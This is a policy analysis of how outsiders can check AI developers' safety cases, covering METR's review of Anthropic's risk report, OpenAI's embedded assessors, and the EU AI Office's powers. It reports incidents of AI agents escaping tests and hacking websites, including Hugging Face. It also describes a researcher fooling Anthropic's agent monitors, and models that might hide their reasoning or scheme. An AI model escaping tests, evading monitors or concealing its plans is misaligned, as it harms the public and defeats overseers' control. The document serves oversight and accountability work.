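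The questionnaire's wording may have nudged people in the same direction. In the form, which METR obtained, Anthropic told staff that the questionnaire was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in the company's scheme for matching safeguards to capabilities. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who read that label knew which answer the company expected. An outsider could not have raised this objection without seeing the form.

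Better wording and finer answer options might not have been enough. METR recommends both, including an option such as "<1% chance", but it also doubts that people can judge these things accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work, and it is especially sceptical when they have to guess the most that an unfamiliar model could do with better tools. Anthropic's survey gives this worry some support, because staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%. It seems more likely that many were guessing than that the model helped some of them more than twenty times as much as others, and people who are guessing could tick "<1%" as easily as "<50%".

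METR writes that the answers to this question leave the level of risk anywhere between 0% and 50%. Strictly, that is the range for the chance that the model meets the entry-level threshold. The chance of a catastrophe must be smaller, because a model that can replace a junior researcher is still far from causing one, but Anthropic did not estimate how much smaller. It based its low estimate of the risk on the model's inability to do the work, so it needed strong evidence of that inability.

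METR also found significant problems in the steps after the survey. Ruling out full automation of AI research doesn't rule out the risk. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the overall direction, research might still speed up enormously and bring on the dangers that Anthropic describes. METR thought that Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early proxy for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this, ideally with evidence comparing how well AI performs in each field.

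### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the case

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It could still agree because it had evidence that was not in the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone.

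Anthropic confidentially showed METR an analysis of how its staff used the model, some further capability results and examples of the model's mistakes. This evidence meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company to call the risk very low.

A conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is inadequate. Whether the conclusion or the argument matters more to a challenger depends on the decision at stake. A regulator deciding in May whether Opus 4.6 should stay on the market mainly needed to know that METR agreed with the conclusion. The flaws in the argument mattered more to a regulator deciding how far to rely on Anthropic's next risk report, which could repeat them.

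Months of uneventful public use can support a decision to keep a model on sale, but a developer can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release the model. METR had also relied on public use in March, when it wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks in which Opus 4.6 had caused no major incidents. If reviewers regularly use evidence from after release to make up for an inadequate safety case, the developer is in effect testing the model on the public.

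METR's rating scale makes this kind of verdict easy to miss. It defines an issue as "critical" only if the issue makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Since outside evidence had persuaded METR of the conclusion, no flaw in Anthropic's argument could be rated critical, however serious. METR says that without the outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply enough. Someone who skims the summary table will see that METR agrees with four of the five main claims, is uncertain about the other, and lists no critical issues, but could miss that METR judges the case inadequate in the same document. A challenger who commissions a review should ask for two separate grades, one for the conclusion and one for the argument as submitted.

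METR agreed that the risk was very low "in any domain", but it says that it lacks the relevant expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good early proxy for those areas, and it did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The lack of public reports of success gives the broader conclusion some support, since many people were using the model and a success would have been hard to hide. That support is weaker in fields where successful researchers would have reasons to keep quiet. A regulator worried about biological research would need a second reviewer.

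### Nine weeks and a right of veto

METR began the third review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement to the report. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, the survey questions, and details of the follow-ups. METR could also use the material it had received for the sabotage review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of that report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April.

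On 27 April METR sent two final versions of its review. One judged the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would supply the missing answer and restore the word "modest". Both came out on 8 May, nine weeks after METR started. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report section nor the review covered.

So even with access, the review came too late to inform the original release. A challenger facing a deadline should expect to spend some of those weeks on exchanges with the developer, though in this case the exchanges were worthwhile. METR had its list of disagreements ready within three weeks, which suggests that a regulator in a hurry could ask for the list first and the polished review later.

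METR's nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication and veto its release, though METR could indicate any redactions. METR explains that the process was still a pilot and that it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions. In the March review, under the same terms, METR had reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training.

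An unused veto can still influence what a reviewer writes. The May review was harsh, which is some evidence that the veto had little or no influence here. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had blocked publication, people would have noticed that the review never appeared. Anthropic gave up very little by allowing this, and any challenger whose expert has to accept a veto should try to get the same permission.

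METR negotiated different terms for a larger exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it published the same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR was making its own assessment, so it did not have to follow the structure of a developer's argument. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.

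None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information. This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. But a company could leave silently until it had approved the release of any confidential information, so one that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part. The reviews of Anthropic's reports had better terms on this point, because METR could announce them while they were under way.

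METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with these companies affected the result. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful reviewer might leave out such a claim, but a civil society group might want the comparisons that METR avoided.

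### The August 2026 report

In April 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. When Anthropic published a new risk report in August, the Trust had not requested an external review, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's report does include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

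An outside reviewer might not have caught everything, because a developer can't share what it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the company's models had unintended access to the internet and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. Before that review, a reviewer who asked Anthropic for a list of incidents could have received an honest answer that left these out.

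Testing a developer's safeguards directly can reveal some of what the developer has missed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of the AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans, and the training pressure that Anthropic first called negligible in 2025 could make them less likely to do so.

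The August report also covers "Model 2". Mowshowitz reports that this model is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, and that Anthropic will use it only internally. In May, METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used that model for months. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to Model 2 because the public will never use it. An outside reviewer would have to rely on Anthropic's own evidence or get permission to test the model.

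## What access and protection do outside experts need?

The access an expert needs depends on the claim in dispute. An expert can check some claims in a safety case with an ordinary account on a public website. Checking others requires training records, or what employees wrote to each other before a release. METR, for example, found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic let it see the questionnaire.

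### Which claims need which access?

An expert with access to the public model can check whether the developer's safeguards block dangerous requests. The expert has to test the version that the developer releases, because a late change can make earlier results irrelevant. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own external testing had confirmed that these safeguards blocked every verified, high-severity cyber "jailbreak" (a trick for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). AISI could not confirm this claim, though it may well be true.

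To test an inability argument, which claims that a model can't do something dangerous, outside experts need a version of the model without safeguards. If the public model refuses to help a novice grow a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking the answer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual restrictions.

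OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought. An expert needs it to check a claim that monitors would notice a model planning to deceive people, because the final answer doesn't show whether the model wrote such a plan in its reasoning.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argues that developers must be able to show four things about "subversion", meaning attempts to undermine the developers' control. These are that training did not reward it, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

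Checking the claim about training requires internal documents, such as the training data, the rewards and a record of what staff changed during training. Questioning the finished model would not settle it, because a model that has learned to hide bad behaviour can look much like one that never learned the behaviour. Checking the claim about internal use requires the company's own logs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Apollo wants this kind of work, so it has an interest in arguing for more outside access, but testing a finished model can't prevent an accident during development.

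A developer may also claim that somebody watches the monitors and has the authority to stop a training run. A document can name that person, but an expert has to talk to staff to find out whether the person has ever used the authority and what happened when they did.

People give interviews after the event and usually know what their employer would like them to say, so internal messages are better evidence of what they thought at the time. Without those messages, an outsider cannot really check a claim that nobody raised a serious objection before release.

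Outside experts also need enough time to use their access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

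### What OpenAI's embedded assessors may see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Access differs considerably from one organisation to another.

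Apollo will place six researchers inside OpenAI for four months to check four claims about subversion, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to provide selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, records of interventions during training, and behaviour that its monitors have flagged. Apollo can also test checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

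METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, monitoring data and records of what the model did. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the company's monitors, but not on its scope.

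Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests would catch a model that deceives people, manipulates them or cheats at its tasks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought. The lab will also see selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documentation. The documentation could be especially useful to later challengers if Transluce can report how well it withstands scrutiny.

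Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a challenger should not count it as an independent check on a safety case.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the job of an auditor in the narrow sense. For example, OpenAI's guidelines let senior leaders veto a training run, but an outsider would not learn from this first phase whether any of them feel able to do it.

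OpenAI's publication terms for Apollo and Transluce are better than its earlier ones. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and Transluce must accept redactions of confidential information, but they can tell readers how those redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined. A regulator or campaign group could use that information to decide what to ask for next.

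Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them. The public will learn least about the models that nobody outside can test, even though Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise when companies use models internally.

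### Is this "employee-like access"?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, just after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Transluce says the access it has received is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It negotiated the terms and wants to continue the work, so it has little reason to exaggerate their limits.

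Some of the restrictions on the outside assessors would be unusual for an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio).

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The industry has indeed not agreed on what an embedded assessor should see, though AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation more generally, and Transluce will use it to document its own. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why the access falls short of one that Altman chose himself. METR offered a workable definition in October, which Mother Jones quotes: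 access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI could apply that test today by asking what one of its own researchers would use to answer the assessor's question.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. This objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's limits on the questions than to its screening of visitors for security risks, which almost any company would want to do. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but insists that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment.

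Anthropic started earlier than OpenAI and promised more. In mid-September it announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. NPR reports that the Faculty staff will have employee-like access. It is unclear from that description whether they can read internal messages, speak to any employee or publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, so the programme is hard to compare with OpenAI's more detailed terms.

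Accenture also has a conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying it for the embedded work, and Accenture separately promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies as part of a business relationship. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic acknowledged in the blog post announcing the arrangement that there were no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reporting (quoted in CNBC, 2026). It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funding.

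### Can developers protect their secrets without shutting experts out?

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Giving an outsider a copy of the model or its training code creates another opportunity for theft. Valuable training methods could also leak to competitors, because the best evaluators often work with several competing companies. Transcripts may contain customers' private conversations, and internal messages will include employees' health problems and pay disputes along with their views on safety.

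Secure rooms greatly reduce the risk of theft. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on devices OpenAI supplies, and OpenAI can screen the staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Under those conditions, the risk of theft still justifies stopping experts from taking documents home, but it is a poor reason to withhold documents that ordinary employees can open.

A secure room protects trade secrets less well, because people remember what they read. Nondisclosure agreements help, and a waiting period before an assessor works for a competitor could help too. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include "cool off periods". A developer can also answer the assessor's question without revealing the whole method. For example, an expert checking whether training penalised a model for writing down bad intentions needs to see how the rewards worked, but may not need every detail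 of how the company made the training efficient.

Privacy is the best argument against giving assessors all of a developer's Slack messages, but an assessor investigating one incident doesn't need them all. The assessor could name the incident and the relevant weeks, and a go-between acceptable to both sides could search the messages and remove personal material. This would be slower than giving the assessor an employee's access and would miss conversations nobody thought to search for, but it would be much better than providing no messages.

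Challengers who cannot enter the secure room will have to rely on summaries. For example, an expert working for a hospital or campaign group might read the confidential evidence and then give the client a summary that the developer has approved for release. The client would have to trust the expert, but could at least learn whether the evidence supports the claim. The summary should list anything the expert requested but did not receive. Otherwise, the client could not tell whether "the expert found no evidence of a problem" means that the expert read everything or that the developer withheld the relevant file.

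Someone also has to settle disputes about what the developer may withhold, because "security" and "intellectual property" are grounds that could cover nearly anything in an AI company. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee, which has some independence from management but is still part of OpenAI's governance. The European Commission has legal powers to demand access, which an assessor working under contract lacks.

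### Can employees speak to outsiders safely?

Apollo can speak to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, and OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

This rule might prevent careless disclosures, but it makes the assessors a poor choice for an employee who wants to report something in confidence. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. The employees who know most about a hidden problem may be especially reluctant to let OpenAI know that they want to talk.

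Apollo also cannot use information from a conversation with an employee in its report unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But OpenAI can still keep the information out of the report if the only evidence for it is what an employee said.

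Employees also had a recent reason to be nervous. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Newspapers identified them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

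Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR in that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

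OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in their public letter. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private, and repeated its commitment to working with outside assessors.

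Both sides link the dismissals to contact with evaluators, but they disagree about whether the employees did anything wrong. In its announcement on 1 October, OpenAI said that the violations included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Without the messages or the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell who is right.

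The dismissals could discourage other employees either way. Employees who do not know what Korbak or Balesni allegedly shared cannot tell how to avoid the same mistake, so their safest choice is to say as little as possible. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak. That is second-hand evidence from one party to the dispute, but the fear would be understandable. OpenAI could reduce it without revealing anything about the three cases by publishing what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to dismiss anyone for following those rules.

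Whistleblower law protects some employees who report dangers, but not necessarily those who talk to an outside evaluator. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as passed in 2025, forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and must make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR or Apollo. Lawmakers could add them, perhaps only if they are bound by confidentiality, so that an employee could get a technical opinion before deciding whether to report to the authorities.

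### What about researchers whom nobody invited?

Most challengers will never work inside a developer like OpenAI. They will test the public model from an ordinary account, where a researcher trying to get dangerous help looks much like a criminal trying to do the same. The developer might close the account and end the research, or it might sue, for example by arguing that the tests broke its terms of service.

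A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. It needs to cover both account bans and lawsuits, because a researcher protected from only one could still lose access to the model or face a legal bill.

The idea comes partly from software security, where researchers often have legal protection and sometimes earn rewards for reporting flaws. At an October 2024 workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, many speakers wanted similar protections for people who test AI. The workshop account on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog, also describes problems that a safe harbour would not solve by itself. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that AI researchers lacked the settled rules that security testers have for reporting flaws. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in one model may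 not know whom to tell if it affects every company that builds products on that model.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a possible system for reporting such flaws, which included a process for adjudicating disputes. A safe harbour needs a similar process, since researchers and developers will disagree about what counts as good faith. If the developer alone decides, it can withdraw protection from the research that embarrasses it most. But unconditional protection would give an excuse to anyone who wanted help with a cyberattack. Reasonable conditions might include testing only from one's own accounts, leaving other people's data alone and giving the developer a short time to fix a dangerous flaw before publication.

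The embedded programmes of 2026 do not meet this need. They give a few invited organisations much better access, but a campaign group that tests a public model from its own account gets nothing from OpenAI's agreements with Apollo or METR. Until a law or the developer's own terms protect such testing, the group would be wise to ask for written permission before it starts. If the developer refuses, the group can at least publish the refusal.

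## How do regulators get the expertise to question a safety case?

Unlike a campaign group, a regulator with legal powers does not have to wait for a developer's permission, but it still needs people who know what to ask for and can judge the answers. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has strong powers and looks outside for much of the expertise it needs to use them.

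### What can the AI Office demand?

The Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of these models since 2 August 2026. *Article 89* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lets it monitor whether they comply with the Act and with any code of practice they have adopted. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations on its behalf.

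If the Office doubted the hypothetical safety case in which sixty novices wrote laboratory plans, it could request the developer's records of the study, obtain access to the model without its filters, and appoint biologists to run a better experiment.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask a developer for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask for every level of access to the model that the developer gives its own employees. The regulation allows much more access than OpenAI has given Transluce. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging, so that the company can't see which questions the evaluators ask.

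These rules concern access to the model and the systems around it. They don't mention interviews with staff or internal messages, though the Commission has a separate power to request documents and information.

If an evaluation goes badly for the developer, *Article 93* lets the European Commission request new safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request safeguards when its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That standard is awkward for anyone with a counter-case because it requires evidence of danger, and showing that thirty people per group is too few might not be enough. The clause on recalling a model requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", though it would be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to request a recall than to request a better filter.

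The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Under the 2026 regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. To make that finding in time, it needs experts who already understand what they are examining.

### What can the AI Office buy for 9.08 million euros?

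In 2025 the Office invited bids for contracts called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9,080,000, split into six lots. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) reported that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme and that bids were due by 25 August.

According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, five of the lots each cover a particular kind of risk. Contractors for these lots run workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of risk should trigger concern. They then build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents, and run complex evaluations on request.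 These can include "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The sixth lot pays for software and methods for testing AI agents.

The new tests will be private to the Commission. A developer can't tune a model to pass a test it has never seen, so private tests reduce the problem that the Volkswagen case illustrates. The power to switch off logging helps keep the tests private after their first use.

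*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by an adviser on EU tenders, lists the budget for each lot. The winners' announcements identify some of the contractors.

| Lot | Budget | Contractors confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8m | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
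| 2. Cyber offence | €2m | Not confirmed |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8m | Not confirmed |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not confirmed |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2m | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08m | Not confirmed |

The adviser, who was looking for clients, worried that "the same standard consultants" win these tenders because they know the paperwork, regardless of how much they know about AI. His worry was reasonable, but specialists won at least Lot 1. FAR.AI (2026) describes itself in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* as a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and its partner SecureBio specialises in biological threats. Lot 5 went to a policy consultancy working with research organisations.

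FAR.AI says Lot 1 lasts three years. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) says work on Lot 5 began in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028, also about three years. If all six lots last that long, the average is about €504,000 per lot per year.

If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, the average lot could employ a little over three people. Alternatively, a full year's money could pay for about ten reviews like the one of DeepMind's safety case, which took four person-months. A placement like Apollo's at OpenAI, with six researchers for four months, would use about 60% of a year's money.

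Lot 1 has a larger budget, €600,000 a year, but six organisations share it. SecureBio (2026) says its part includes supplying existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, building new ones to fill gaps, and measuring how human experts perform for comparison. An uplift study could take a large share of the budget. Paying 300 novices €200 a day for two days would cost €120,000, excluding laboratory rent and graders' pay.

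The contracts can give the Office a decent set of tests and a few people to call, but they can't pay for a thorough review of every new model from every large developer. The Office can spread the cost of a good test over many models, but it is harder to reuse a check of whether one developer's argument supports its conclusion. The tender is for risk models and evaluations, and the notice doesn't specify who will look for faulty inferences in a safety case.

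The notice also doesn't say whether winning one of its lots makes a contractor an independent expert with the right to evaluate a model under Article 92. Under the later regulation, the Commission can appoint such experts through an open call, from a standing list, directly from its scientific panel, or through a procedure under the EU's general financial rules. A contractor that has built a test might therefore still need a separate appointment before running it on a developer's confidential model.

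### What can the scientific panel do?

The Commission also has a scientific panel of independent experts. era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the panel's appointment in June. The panel advises the Office and can warn it about a dangerous model without being asked.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission selects scientific panel members through an open call, for renewable two-year terms, based on relevant expertise and independence from AI developers. The panel can have at most 60 members. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, including 11 of the 12 allowed from other countries. The Commission might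 have appointed more experts from Britain and North America, where several of the largest developers are based, if the rules had allowed it.

The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert". The European Commission's text of *Article 90* lets the panel send one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for the systemic-risk category. An alert must give the facts and the reasons for concern. The Office can respond by requesting information, evaluating the model or asking for restrictions, but it doesn't have to do any of these.

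The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on a complete alert, though it can pause the deadline by asking for more information. That is much shorter than the nine weeks METR spent on a few pages of Anthropic's risk report, but it covers only the decision on whether to act. If the Office does act, the panel supplies three members to advise on the measures.

Getting evidence for an alert is harder. A panel member leading a task can ask the Office to obtain documents from a developer, but only if a third of the panel agrees and the Office considers the request necessary and proportionate. Only that member and the other contributors to the task, normally two, may read them. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all seats are full. At least 28 of those 31 voters would have to rely on colleagues' accounts of any confidential evidence.

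The pay rules also discourage initiative. Members receive a fee for tasks the Office has requested, but the rules don't guarantee one for alerts that members prepare on their own. An expert who suspects a problem the Office hasn't noticed may have to investigate it for free.

Some of the early criticism of the panel may have led to changes in the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (November 2024) objected to a draft that required more than a simple majority for alerts, and it asked for members' declarations of interest to be public. Under the final rules, a simple majority is enough and the Commission must publish the declarations. The institute also wanted the Office to publish a summary of its decision on each alert. The final rules don't require this, so the Office could dismiss a serious warning without the public learning why.

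During their term, panel members must not be employees of an AI developer or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence". But they serve in a personal capacity, and the rule doesn't clearly cover a contract between a developer and a member's employer. Charlotte Stix, for example, is a panel member who worked at Apollo Research in November 2025, when she and her colleagues there published a report on loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). A year later OpenAI chose Apollo as one of its embedded assessors. If Stix still works at Apollo, her employer needs OpenAI's cooperation while she may have to vote on an alert about an OpenAI model. Nothing suggests that she would vote improperly, and she has to declare anything that might reasonably look like a conflict. The Commission also considers conflicts when it assigns tasks. The rules do not require a member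 with a conflict to abstain from voting on an alert, although the panel's rules of procedure could.

### What do developers have to hand over?

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, evaluate their models and report serious incidents, as European Commission guidance explains. Under the July 2025 version of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply, developers that sign give the Office their company-wide safety framework and a report on each new model. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, so it works as a safety case. It is normally due by the time the developer puts the model on the market, which leaves the Office little time to find a flaw before the public starts using the model.

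The Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test each model, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already passed a suitable assessment, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

Both exceptions make sense. Repeatedly testing near-identical models would waste experts' time, and a developer can't hire evaluators when none are available. But whether a new model is "similarly safe" may be exactly what a challenger disputes. The second exception means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the Code just when the Office most needs an outside opinion. The Office could add to the shortage if it hires the best evaluators itself and its conflict rules discourage them from also working for developers.

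### What has the Office done since August 2026?

The Commission opened several routes for complaints around the time its powers began. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain that the model's developer has broken its duties under the Act. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to people and organisations more generally, but it excludes complaints about those duties, so the hospital in the pathogen example could not use it to challenge the developer's assessment of systemic risk. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* also describes an anonymous tool for whistleblowers, open to "eligible professionals".

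On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models and on whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing. These steps don't show that the Office has found fault with any developer's safety case. The Office may still have been active, because it can request information and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings.

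The hospital has one indirect route. If at least three panel members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside groups to gather evidence for an alert, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. A hospital with a good counter-case would therefore do well to send it to panel members who know the subject.

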